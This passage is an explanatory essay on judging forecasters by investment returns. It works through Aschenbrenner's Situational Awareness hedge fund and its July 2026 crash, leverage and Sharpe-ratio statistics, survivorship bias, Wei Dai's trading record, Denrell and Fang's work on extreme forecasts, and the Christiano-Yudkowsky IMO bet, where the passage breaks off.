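In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher in his early twenties, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI would transform the economy within years and would need vast numbers of chips, data centres and power plants. Others have since graded the essay's predictions, but Aschenbrenner bet on them himself through a hedge fund of the same name. (A hedge fund is a private investment pool that can borrow money and bet on falling prices.) He had no professional investing experience, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026) reports that the fund's premise, as stated on its website, is that AI will drive global market returns "over the next decade".

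### From launch to June 2026

Almost all the return figures come from the fund's letters to investors, as reported by journalists. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), a German article for investors, gives the starting capital as about $225 million. The fund's letter of November 2026 gives a little over $100 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the letter at length. The blogger kiankyars (2026), working from regulatory filings, puts the first sale to investors on November 1, 2024, so the larger figure may include money that arrived in the following weeks.

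The fund bought shares in companies that supply AI developers with chips, memory, data centres and power. It also took short positions in software companies that Aschenbrenner expected AI to undercut, so it would profit if their share prices fell. Its largest stake in a private company was in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. Over the same period, the S&P 500 returned 6% and an index of technology hedge funds returned 7%, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. By October, some people saw Aschenbrenner as a "rare genius" and others, including former OpenAI colleagues, saw him as a "lucky novice", according to Fortune (2025).

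The fund gained 193% in 2025, so it roughly doubled in the second half of the year. It then gained 270% in the first five months of 2026 and was up 439% by the end of June, so it gained 46% in June alone. According to the November letter, the fund's capital grew from just over $4 billion to around $40 billion in those six months. The $45 billion peak that newspapers often quote includes borrowed money.

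### The July crash

Shares in AI suppliers fell steeply in July 2026. Freedom Bunker gives the fund's own breakdown of its losses. The fund had started the month with $1.60 of shares and $1 of short positions for every dollar of capital. Its shares in the memory makers SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55% to 65%. It had bet against Micron, another memory maker, partly as protection against such a fall, but Micron dropped only about 30%. Shares in the software and outsourcing companies it had bet against rose by 30% to 50%.

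By July 22 the fund was down 31% for the month before fees. Two days later Aschenbrenner wrote to investors inviting them to send more money on August 1, which he called "a particularly good time to add funds", according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026). By then the banks that had lent to the fund were making margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when the assets behind a loan lose value.

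On the night of July 29 the fund sold around $16 billion of shares in a single trade, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*. The buyer was Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Citadel paid more than 10% below the market price and that the fund had $10 billion of capital left. Several reports said that Citadel had bought the entire public portfolio, but Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, reported that it bought only the part financed with borrowed money. Their report fits the November letter, which said that the fund closed every short position and sold half of its public shares. The fund kept its stake in Anthropic.

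The fund had lost 67% in a month. It was still up 80% for the year, according to the letter Aschenbrenner sent that day (Sen and Saini, 2026), and it no longer had any debt. In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed the fund's banks. Such an inquiry can end without any action and doesn't mean that the fund is its target (Fortune, 2026).

### October and the November letter

The fund lost 65% over the third quarter as a whole, which left it up 88.5% for the year to September. It must therefore have gained about 6% over August and September. By the end of September it had rebuilt a portfolio of AI shares and options. Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse* lists a stake in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, as the largest holding. The fund also owned call options (rights to buy shares at a fixed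 price until a certain date) on companies including Nebius and Sandisk.

AI shares then fell again. According to Freedom Bunker, every share behind the new portfolio fell by 36% to 58% between September 30 and late November, and about two-thirds of the portfolio was in call options, which can become worthless when shares fall that far. Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* points out that the 88.5% does not include these declines. How much the fund lost in those weeks depends on whether it had changed its holdings since September.

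The letter of November 24 ran to 167 pages, most of them about the future. Aschenbrenner expects 2027 to bring three years' worth of AI progress at the old pace, Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research and development by November 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2028. He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to have combined annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. For Anthropic alone he projects up to $1.2 trillion, or $420 billion under heavy regulation. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that analysts expect Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2027 to be about $130 billion, but cautions that full-year revenue and a year-end rate are different measures. Aschenbrenner gives a probability for at least one of his forecasts, a 10% chance that governments shut AI down after a catastrophe.

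These forecasts will be much easier to score than the fund's trades, because they have dates and can be checked without knowing how much Aschenbrenner staked on them.

### The verdict depends on the date

The table gives the value of one dollar in the fund, calculated from the reported returns, for three dates of entry.

| Value at the end of | Invested at the start of 2025 | Invested at the start of 2026 | Invested at the end of June 2026 |
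|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $1.47 | | |
| December 2025 | $2.93 | $1.00 | |
| May 2026 | $10.84 | $3.70 | |
| June 2026 | $15.79 | $5.39 | $1.00 |
| July 2026 | $5.21 | $1.78 | $0.33 |
| September 2026 | $5.52 | $1.89 | $0.35 |

An investor from the first column had almost 16 times her original investment in June and about 5.5 times in September. Someone who joined at the end of June needed a 186% gain from September's level to break even.

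If these multiples had come from full Kelly bets on yes/no contracts, the evidence for Aschenbrenner over the market would have dropped from 16 to 1 in June to about 5 to 1 a month later. The multiples can't be read this way because of how the fund traded, but their fall shows how much of the apparent evidence could disappear in a month.

The first column is a time-weighted return, which compounds the returns of successive periods regardless of how much money was in the fund during each. A money-weighted return gives more weight to periods when the fund held more money. It is the single yearly rate at which all the deposits, each counted from the day it arrived, would have grown into the final balance.

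A fund's time-weighted return can be positive while its money-weighted return is negative. Suppose one client put in $100 at the start of 2025 and a second put in $1,000 at the end of June 2026. By then the first client's money had grown to $1,579, so the fund held $2,579. After the 65% loss it held $903, and the clients had together lost $197. The time-weighted return is still a gain of 166% a year, but the money-weighted return is a loss of about 44% a year.

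The real fund also received most of its deposits late. Even $225 million would have grown to only $660 million during 2025, yet the fund began 2026 with over $4 billion, so most of that was new deposits and their earnings. Freedom Bunker reports that profits made up about 90% of the growth in the first half of 2026, which leaves around $3.6 billion of further deposits. Investors had therefore deposited less than $8 billion in total. If $10 billion was left after the July sale, each dollar deposited had become roughly $1.30, or somewhat more because part of the $4 billion was already profit. This estimate ignores withdrawals and uses rounded inputs, but it is far below the $5.21 in the table.

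The time-weighted return is usually a fairer measure of a manager's decisions, because clients choose when to deposit. It gives equal weight to a month with $200 million under management and a month with $40 billion, since both are equally informative about the manager's foresight. The money-weighted return measures how much that foresight benefited the clients who relied on it.

### Inferring beliefs from leverage

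A large position looks like a confident forecast, and with a few assumptions it is possible to work out how confident. Suppose an investor holds f dollars of shares for each dollar of her own capital, so that f is her leverage. If the shares return R in a short period, over and above the interest on her loan, her wealth is multiplied by about 1 + fR. The logarithm of that is roughly fR − f²R²/2. Write μ for the expected excess return over a year and σ for the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly return. Her expected growth in log wealth is then:

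growth = fμ − f²σ²/2

The gain rises in proportion to leverage, but the cost of volatility rises with its square. Growth peaks where the slope, μ − fσ², is zero:

best leverage = μ/σ²

This is Kelly betting applied to shares, and it can be used in reverse to estimate the excess return an investor expects. According to the German article, the fund held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of capital. If AI shares have a volatility of 50% and Aschenbrenner was maximising log wealth, he expected an excess return of 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 100% a year.

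Too much leverage can ruin an investor who is right about the direction of prices. With an expected excess return of 20% and a volatility of 40%, the best leverage is 0.2/0.16 = 1.25, and log wealth grows by 0.125 a year. At twice that leverage, 2.5, log wealth does not grow. At fourfold leverage its growth is 0.8 − 1.28 = −0.48, so in a typical year the investor loses 38% of her wealth. Her average wealth still rises because a few extremely lucky outcomes pull it up. These figures assume that prices move in small steps and that the investor constantly adjusts her position, so they make high leverage look better than it is. Cabot Wealth's *Hedge Fund Intrigue* points out that at fourfold leverage a sudden fall of 25% wipes out all the investor's capital.

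The estimate of 100% is fragile, first because the fund's leverage is uncertain. According to the November letter, the fund held shares worth 1.6 times its capital and shorts worth 1 times its capital at the start of July, well below the fourfold leverage reported in the press. Both figures could be right, because leverage rises as losses reduce capital. If the fund made no trades before July 22, when it had lost 31%, its long and short positions would by then have totalled between 3.3 and 4.2 times its remaining capital. At 50% volatility, a position of 1.6 times capital implies an expected excess return of 40%. If the shorts cancelled an equal amount of the shares' risk, as a hedge is supposed to, the net position was 0.6 times capital, which implies 15%.

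The investor's appetite for risk is also unknown. An investor who stakes half the Kelly amount must expect a return of 200% a year to hold the fourfold position, while a reckless one who stakes double the Kelly amount need only expect 50%. Hedge fund managers also usually take a share of profits without refunding losses, which gives them a reason to take more risk with clients' money than with their own. A position therefore reflects a combination of the investor's beliefs about returns and volatility and her appetite for risk.

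Even the expected return is, by itself, weak evidence about AI, because someone who is 95% sure of an AI boom should expect no unusual profit from shares whose buyers are all equally sure.

The fund's later history shows that an investor's positions may follow his beliefs only loosely. Between June and November, Aschenbrenner's stated forecasts remained as bold as before, but his borrowing fell to zero. Someone who saw only the fund's debts would conclude that he had lost faith in AI over the summer. His exposure fell by less than his debt, because call options magnify gains and losses much as borrowed money does, but a holder who has paid for an option in full can't get a margin call. Sen, in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*, reports that Aschenbrenner expects to borrow again eventually, at lower levels.

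### Right about AI, wrong about leverage

Many commentators judged the forecast separately from the fund. The Decoder made this defence in the title of its article, *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Aaron Brown, a former head of research at the investment firm AQR, argues more generally that fortunes depend on how a trade is sized, timed and financed, not on being right. Aschenbrenner wrote in November that many of the fund's predictions had come true, and he blamed the July loss on how he had built the fund.

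There is good evidence for this. Anthropic's revenue rose from a rate of $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. The fund bought into Anthropic when the company was worth about $60 billion, and by the stock-market flotation in November the stake had multiplied by almost 15. It bought SK Hynix at around 180,000 won a share and saw the price reach 2.9 million. Even after the shares had lost nearly two-thirds of that, they stood at more than five times what the fund had paid. An investor who bought these two in early 2025 with her own money, and then did nothing, did extremely well. (They are the letter's showpieces, of course. Kioxia was down 80%.)

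Leverage accounts for only part of the July loss. The fund's main holdings fell by 35% to 47% within weeks, so an investor without any debt would also have lost heavily. Aschenbrenner wrote that July "should have been a 50%+ drawdown", meaning that even a well-built version of his fund would have lost at least half its value. By autumn the fund had no loans, and the shares it had bet on still fell by between a third and three-fifths.

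Borrowed money enlarged the fund's 439% gain as well as its 67% loss, so anyone who sets aside the July loss because of leverage should also set aside much of the gain from the first half of 2026. That would leave a good return on AI shares in a period when many people held them.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, rejects the separation between a forecast and the size of the position based on it. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) reports his argument that conviction, which the industry treats as a virtue, leads investors to concentrate and borrow until a bad month ruins them. On this view, the size of the fund's position was part of its forecast, and that size was wrong.

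The formula for the best leverage supports a version of this reply. An investor who uses too much leverage has overestimated the return, underestimated the volatility or had too much appetite for risk, and the first two are mistaken beliefs. According to Freedom Bunker, the letter describes July as worse than the worst weeks of the dot-com crash in the fund's model. So the model seems to have given far too little probability to a fall of that size, and to the shares and the shorts losing money together. Those are forecasting errors, and a probability written down in June for "SK Hynix halves within a month" would have exposed them.

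However, these are errors about markets, and someone with excellent judgment about AI could have made them. An investor might be certain that a share will rise tenfold by 2030 but think it may halve first. If she borrows enough to hold two dollars of shares for each dollar of capital, a halving wipes her out, even if the share later rises tenfold. The fund's premise was about a decade, but its lenders could demand money within days. Aschenbrenner concedes in his November letter that being too early is the same as being wrong. That is true for a borrower, but someone judging his forecasts of AI progress has no reason to use the lenders' timetable.

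The defence seems right that the July margin call is hardly evidence about how soon AI will automate research. But it is much weaker as praise for the founder's forecasts. If leverage and market mood can cause losses regardless of whether the founder is right about AI, they could just as easily have caused the fund's earlier gains.

### How long a return record must be

Investors measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above the risk-free interest rate (the excess return) divided by the volatility. A fund with a ratio of 1 might have an excess return of 20% and a volatility of 20%, or 60% for both. A ratio of 1 is very good over most long periods.

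After T years, the standard error of the average yearly return is σ/√T. The measured average should therefore be about Sharpe ratio × √T standard errors above zero. Setting this equal to two, a common threshold for ruling out luck, gives:

years needed = 4/(Sharpe ratio)²

A fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of returns before its average excess return can be expected to be two standard errors above zero. With a ratio of 0.5 it needs sixteen years, and with a ratio of 2 it needs one. Using daily returns doesn't reduce the time needed, because more frequent data improves the estimate of volatility but not of the average growth rate, which depends only on the record's start and end points.

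Situational Awareness had a 21-month record from the start of 2025 to September 2026. Over that long, a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would be expected to have an average return only 1.3 standard errors above zero. Situational Awareness's gains were so large that it still looked skilled for a while. Its reported returns cover four periods up to June 2026 and six up to September. A simple random-walk estimate from the logarithms of those returns puts the average 2.8 standard errors above zero at the end of June, but only 0.6 above zero three months later.

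The July loss lowered the average return and, more damagingly, raised the estimated annual volatility from about 80% to about 200%. Judged by the returns up to June, a 67% loss in one month was more than five standard deviations below the mean. Estimates from four or six numbers are very rough, but the jump illustrates a problem with any short record of a leveraged fund, which can look steady because it doesn't yet include a crash.

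A return of zero is also an easy benchmark to beat. A fund that borrows to buy chip shares will do well whenever chip shares do, whether or not its manager has any insight. Testing for insight would require comparing the fund with an ordinary chip fund that used the same leverage, and the uncertainty in that comparison takes years to shrink too. The threshold for evidence should be higher still for a fund that became famous because of its returns.

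### Close to a single bet

The fund's positions were too closely related to count as many separate forecasts. According to Asianet Newsable, memory makers accounted for more than half of its main holdings before the crash. The shorts added little variety because, as AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) puts it, the bets on hardware and against software "pointed the same way". Both would gain if investors became more excited about AI and lose if the excitement faded.

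If a fund has 30 positions and the average correlation between their profits is 0.7, the effective number of independent outcomes is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.7), or about 1.4. The 0.7 is a guess, but the July results suggest that the correlation was high that month. The fund's results amount to roughly one boom and one crash in investors' opinion of AI.

The fund's Anthropic stake is partly an exception, because the company stayed private until November and its value did not move with the daily market. Profits from that stake may reflect access as well as foresight. Aschenbrenner knows many people at the leading AI companies, and he discloses in the letter that his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. He says the couple never discuss confidential company information.

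### A fund that moves the prices that judge it

By 2026 Situational Awareness was large and famous enough to affect the prices of its own holdings, so its returns are an imperfect measure of how accurate its forecasts were. Other investors searched its quarterly filings for the next big AI trade, according to The Straits Times. When they copied its purchases, they pushed up the share prices and the fund's reported return.

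In July the same attention hurt the fund. Cabot Wealth describes how traders who guessed that the fund would soon have to sell did so first. Prices fell further and the fund's lenders asked for more collateral, which made the sale more likely. Aschenbrenner compared the process to a bank run. *Very expensive scars*, a longer account of the July letter in Financial Express, reports that he saw selling pressure build on the stocks that the public associated with the fund. Fortune (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that the fund's troubles lowered prices across equity markets. Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in the fund, lost about $15 billion that month.

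On July 30, after the fund had sold, an index of American semiconductor shares rose by about 8.5%, SK Hynix by as much as 30%, and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy by as much as 40%. Microsoft had just reported strong earnings, so the end of the forced selling can't explain the whole rebound, and nobody can reliably tell how much each contributed. To the extent that the fund's own distress caused the fall, the 67% loss overstates how wrong Aschenbrenner was about the value of those companies, and by the same reasoning the 439% gain overstates how right he had been.

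Aschenbrenner remained influential after the crash. Shares in SharonAI, which he recommended in his November letter, rose by more than 50% in the days after the letter began to circulate, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. The company had been the fund's largest listed holding at the end of September. Anyone scoring the recommendation a week later would have counted it as a success, even if the shares rose only because readers of the letter bought them.

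The fund may also have affected the businesses themselves. According to the letter, it arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix. If that meeting led to orders for memory chips, Aschenbrenner helped create part of the demand he forecast.

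## Investors who report that they profited from early views on AI

Private investors can choose whether to disclose their results, unlike the Situational Awareness fund, whose collapse journalists covered as closely as its rise. Some people who took AI seriously years before most of the market have since said they made a great deal of money, which may tempt readers to trust their other opinions.

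Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money and decision theory, has described his returns in unusual detail on an online forum. On February 10, 2020, he cashed out about 10% of his portfolio and bought put options on the S&P 500, which pay off if the index falls. The options first lost about 40% of their value. COVID-19 began to crash the markets a little over a week after he bought them, and by his recollection they rose to between 30 and 50 times what he had paid before ending up worthless. He sold some along the way and made about ten times his stake, which roughly doubled his portfolio.

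He then traded more or less full time for a couple of years. In February 2026 he estimated that he had about nine times what he started with, or 4.5 times excluding the first doubling, while the S&P 500 had returned 127%. He does not attribute these gains to AI. He turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because of moral qualms, and he says the stake would have grown 350-fold.

### Skill or luck in Dai's returns

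Dai says the benefits of trading include learning how far to trust his own judgment and making his ideas slightly more credible. Both depend on his returns being partly due to skill, and he says he is unsure whether they are.

As evidence of skill, he says he used many strategies on a large number of companies, without very high leverage. Other members of the forum had made very high returns, but as far as he knew they had all relied on leverage or on a few volatile shares or sectors. He also thinks his intellectual interests have repeatedly led him towards extraordinary investments, though he missed several, including mining Bitcoin when it first came out.

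However, he can't say what his skill consists of beyond trial and error, intuition and some knowledge of finance. He concedes that luck is hard to rule out without a log of his trades. A hedge fund manager he followed did about as well as he did in 2020 and 2021 but not in earlier years, which suggests that those two years were unusually profitable for people who traded as they did.

About a year and a half into his trading, Dai reported a sevenfold gain. A sceptic on the forum replied that Bitcoin and Tesla shares had done as well since January 2020. The sceptic wanted to see around 1,000 trades, and pointed out that a sevenfold gain from 250 trades, each using 5% of Dai's capital, would require a return of more than 15% per trade. Dai thought he had made perhaps a few hundred trades.

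A sevenfold gain by 2021 and a ninefold gain by 2026 imply growth of less than 30% in between, or around 6% a year. The S&P 500 averaged nearly 15% a year over the whole period. The two gains may not be comparable, since both are rough figures and the earlier one was before tax. Dai says that his opportunities shrank as the market became more efficient and his portfolio grew. But if the figures are even roughly right, he gained nearly all of his advantage over the market in the first eighteen months, so his record of beating it is much shorter than six years.

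Without the pandemic trade, he finished with about twice as much as someone who had held the index. How surprising that is depends on how much risk he took. An unskilled investor whose yearly returns typically differ from the market's by 30 percentage points will be at least that far ahead after six years about one time in six, by luck alone. If the typical difference is 15 points, this will happen only about 3% of the time.

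### How much a winning streak proves

Suppose 1,000 investors each have an even chance of beating the market every year. About 31 of them (1,000/2⁵) will beat it five years in a row. Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 are skilled and beat the market 70% of the time. On average, 8.4 of the 50 (50 × 0.7⁵) will win five years in a row, as will 29.7 of the other 950. The probability that a five-year winner is skilled is therefore 8.4/38.1, or about 22%.

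The five-year streak is evidence of skill, with a likelihood ratio of 0.168/0.031, or 5.4. It raises the probability that the investor is skilled from 5% to 22%, so the winner is still more likely to have been lucky. A ten-year streak would raise the probability of skill to 60%. These figures depend heavily on how common skill is. If only 1% of investors are skilled, a five-year winner has a 5% chance of being skilled.

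The 22% figure is the same whether an onlooker chose the investor in advance or heard of her only because she won, provided that skilled and lucky winners are equally likely to come to his attention. Selection distorts conclusions about groups more. A thousand coin-tossers would produce 31 success stories, so a dozen such stories are weak evidence that people with early views on AI are good investors. If 50 of the thousand were skilled, there would be 38 success stories, but chance alone typically moves the count by five or six, so even a complete count would hardly show whether anyone was skilled.

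These figures assume that investors win or lose independently, but the results of people who all bought AI shares were not independent. In a hypothetical five-year boom, everyone who holds AI shares beats the market every year. If all 50 skilled investors hold them, and so do 30% of the rest for no good reason, there are 335 five-year winners, and only 15% of them are skilled.

### Who invests and who survives

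Many people with early views on AI never bet money on them. Dai wants a pause in AI development, and he says other AI investments would have raised the same ethical problem as investing in Anthropic. Others lacked the money or didn't know anyone who could help them invest in a private company. Investors' profits are therefore little evidence about the forecasts of people who didn't invest, which may have been just as accurate.

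Those who do invest take very different amounts of risk, and the riskiest investors are overrepresented at the top of any ranking by profit. Suppose 900 careful investors beat the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 100 reckless investors trail it by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 60. In a typical year, about 19 people will beat the market by more than 50 points, and 18 of them will be reckless. Anyone who recruited from the top of the ranking would hire almost entirely from the group with the worse average return. About 23 other reckless investors will trail the market by more than 50 points that year, and many of them will give up.

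When such failures disappear from the data, the remaining winners can look consistent as well as successful. By the early 1990s, several studies had found that mutual funds with good past returns tended to keep doing well. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that leaving out failed funds can create this pattern when some funds are more volatile than others. In the paper's numerical examples, the effect could be strong enough to account for the earlier findings.

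Suppose 400 bold funds each beat or trail the market by 30 percentage points every year on the toss of a coin, and 400 cautious funds do the same by 5 points. Any fund that trails by 30 points closes. After two years, all 400 cautious funds remain, along with the 100 bold funds that won twice. Of these 500 survivors, 300 won in the first year, and 200 of those (67%) won again in the second. Of the 200 that lost in the first year, only half won in the second. A researcher with data on the survivors alone would conclude that winners tend to keep winning, although coin tosses decided every result.

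*J Shape of Performance Persistence* cites this as a reason to doubt several later findings of persistence too, and extends the analysis to funds sorted into more than two groups. Studying a longer period doesn't remove the bias. When funds close after several bad years rather than one, the bias typically grows with the length of the period, but at a slowing rate.

### Who speaks and whom the audience remembers

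Dai says he wrote partly to correct a bias in the other direction. He thinks at least a couple of people in his community have made comparable returns, even without cryptocurrency, and keep quiet for privacy. If nobody speaks up, others will underestimate what is possible.

He may well be right about the silent winners, but losers have at least as much reason to keep quiet. Suppose 100 people bet on their views, ten of them multiply their money by nine, and the other 90 lose half. On average, they end up with 1.35 times what they put in. If only winners write about it, readers will see an average of nine times, even if two of the ten winners say nothing. Dai guessed in 2021 that two or three readers of the forum could become good traders, and he thought it worthwhile for readers to try even if ten times as many failed. Few of the twenty or thirty who failed would be likely to write about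 it.

Lucky winners may also be more eager to talk than skilled ones. The University of Chicago Booth School of Business describes experiments in which people tried to predict random events. Those who happened to do well tended to credit their skill, and believed they could tell others how to repeat their success. They also made riskier bets afterwards. If lucky five-year winners are twice as likely to talk as skilled ones, the chance that a winner who talks is skilled falls from 22% to 12%.

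A speaker can also choose which year to start from. An investor with even chances each year has a 3% probability of winning in five consecutive years named in advance, but an 11% probability of winning five years in a row at some point in a ten-year career. For a skilled investor, the probability rises by a smaller factor, from 17% to 42%. If we know only that someone had a five-year streak at some point in ten years, the probability that they are skilled is 17%.

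Audiences forget most of the failures that people report. The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics about his mother, a self-proclaimed psychic who predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in fifteen years and talked a lot about those two predictions, but he had to remind her of the other thirteen. Levitt points out that someone whose wild prediction comes true has every reason to keep mentioning it, and that usually nobody gains by listing the ones that failed.

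Gardner's *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* compares the octopus that became famous for predicting World Cup matches with Bill Miller, a fund manager who beat the S&P 500 fifteen years in a row. If 1,000 managers each tossed a coin once a year, the chance that at least one would win every toss in a particular fifteen-year period is 3%. The chance that at least one would win fifteen in a row at some point over forty years is about a third.

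Audiences also look for lessons in such people's habits. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* mentions a 2018 newspaper article that analysed the morning routines of 300 "high achievers". One would also need to know the routines of people who had achieved little to learn whether early rising helps.

### Correct extreme forecasts as a sign of poor judgment

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) concludes that, under some conditions, a spectacular success should lower our opinion of a forecaster. The paper uses a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional economists.

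Denrell and Fang used seven consecutive rounds of the Wall Street Journal's twice-yearly forecasting survey, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. In each round, about 50 economists predicted figures such as inflation and interest rates. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. The more often an economist correctly predicted extreme outcomes, the larger their average error over all forecasts tended to be, with a correlation of 0.53.

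Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, was the least accurate of all, missing by 41.5% on average compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was the most accurate in the final survey by forecasting high inflation when most expected it to be low. He credited his forecast to a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

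This happens because extreme events are rare, so someone who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang's view that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make such calls. A simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve, and a boom is any year more than two standard deviations above average. Two forecasters see the same indicator, which equals growth plus a random error that varies as much as growth does. On average, half of a reading's distance from the average is noise, so the careful forecaster halves that distance, while the other takes the reading at face value.

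| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of booms predicted | 6% | 63% |
| Share of predicted booms that happen | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error, all years | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the two types are equally common, ten out of eleven people who correctly predict a boom will be overreactors, even though overreactors' average squared error is twice as large as the other type's.

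A writer at Daily Speculations, an investing blog, objects that the economists' data cover only three years and that the correlation of 0.53 is partly built into the measure. The first objection is serious because all the economists faced the same few surprises, so the effective number of outcomes is small and another three years might have favoured different people. The second is weaker. People who make many extreme forecasts will have both more hits and more large errors, but that is the mechanism Denrell and Fang propose. A correct extreme forecast normally reduces a person's average error, so the hits themselves can't make these economists less accurate.

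The problem becomes worse when people examine forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the good forecaster. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who know this have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks their forecasts unless the disaster or boom happens, and then they look brilliant.

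The AI boom was one such dramatic event. Denrell and Fang's result probably applies to people who regularly announce technological revolutions, and to people who became certain about AI after one impressive demonstration, as Sohn became certain about inflation after hearing about jeans. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast instead of outcome. For AI, that would mean finding everyone who predicted in 2015 that some technology would transform the economy within ten years and counting how many were right, instead of starting with those who were right about AI.

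The result applies less easily to someone who gave a probability. A person who gave the boom a 20% chance when others gave it 2% was bold, but her other forecasts may show that she is well calibrated. Denrell and Fang measure ability by average accuracy, but an investor can reasonably accept many misses for one very large gain.

The result also depends on the consensus using the evidence well. If everyone else in the model ignored the indicator and always forecast average growth, their average squared error would be 1.0, the same as the overreactor's. Economists had decades of experience with inflation, but nobody had seen anything quite like the recent growth of AI. Someone who departed from the consensus on AI may have been overreacting or may have been one of the few to take the evidence seriously, and we can't tell which from a single success.

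Forecasters who overreact can still provide useful information. In the model, booms happen in 2.3% of all years but in 18% of the years for which the overreactor predicts one, so a boom is about eight times as likely when she predicts it. Halving her forecasts would make them as accurate as the careful forecaster's, because both have the same information.

### Making such records more informative

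Selection weakens the evidence from investors' success but does not eliminate it, and better records can recover much of what is lost. Mutual fund researchers deal with survivorship by deciding in advance which funds to follow. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1996) followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged. *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard* (2018) warns against relying on the complete records of surviving strategies while ignoring the shorter records of discontinued ones.

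An old online conversation about investing in AI can serve as such a list. One participant suggested TSMC, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, ASML and Nvidia. Somebody later calculated that these shares, weighted by company size, would have returned 60% a year, though the six picks amount to little more than one bet. The conversation also mentioned an AI index fund, which gained only 12% in 2024 while a broader technology fund gained 34%. Both ideas were written down beforehand, so the fund's disappointing result counts as well.

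A fixed list can also consist of one person. A member of Dai's forum defended Dai by arguing that he had already invested very well in cryptocurrency and domain names, and that his old advice had come to mind before the pandemic trade paid off. If reasons like these justify a 20% chance of skill before a five-year streak, the streak raises it to 57%. But the earlier successes need the same scrutiny. In 2026 Dai listed his domain name as a near miss because he hadn't sold it when he could have made more than a thousand times his money.

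Complete records would show how much risk an investor took and how much of the gain came from a rising market. Dai tried to compile his after a reader asked for his Sharpe ratio. He had more than 1,000 monthly statements and started with two consecutive ones from a main account. The account's value had fallen by 20% between them, and neither he nor two AI models could work out why from a statement of over 70 pages, so he set the project aside. His difficulty suggests that a lack of complete records is not in itself a sign that an investor is hiding something.

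Dated reasoning is the most useful evidence of calibration, especially if it includes probabilities. Suppose an investor wrote in 2022 that chatbots would soon have 100 million users, that chip makers would fail to meet demand and that data centres would run short of electricity. She gave each a 60% chance when others gave 30%. If the events were independent and all three happened, the likelihood ratio in her favour would be 2³, or 8. Her profit on chip shares could not provide that evidence. But if all three depended on a single AI boom, so that they would happen together or not at all, the ratio would be only 2.

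## Public bets about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad

People who argue about AI in public rarely put probabilities and dates on their claims, but Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did in February 2022. Both researchers fear that AI could lead to catastrophe, but they disagree about how suddenly it will become powerful. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six very hard problems.

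Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after publishing the post and emailing him. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the year. Both men staked their credibility rather than money.

### What happened in July 2025

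OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on July 19, 2025, and Google DeepMind announced one two days later. Both companies' models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Olympiad coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students', though Luong and Lockhart (2025) note in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the coordinators did not check the system that produced them. OpenAI hired three former medallists, who graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

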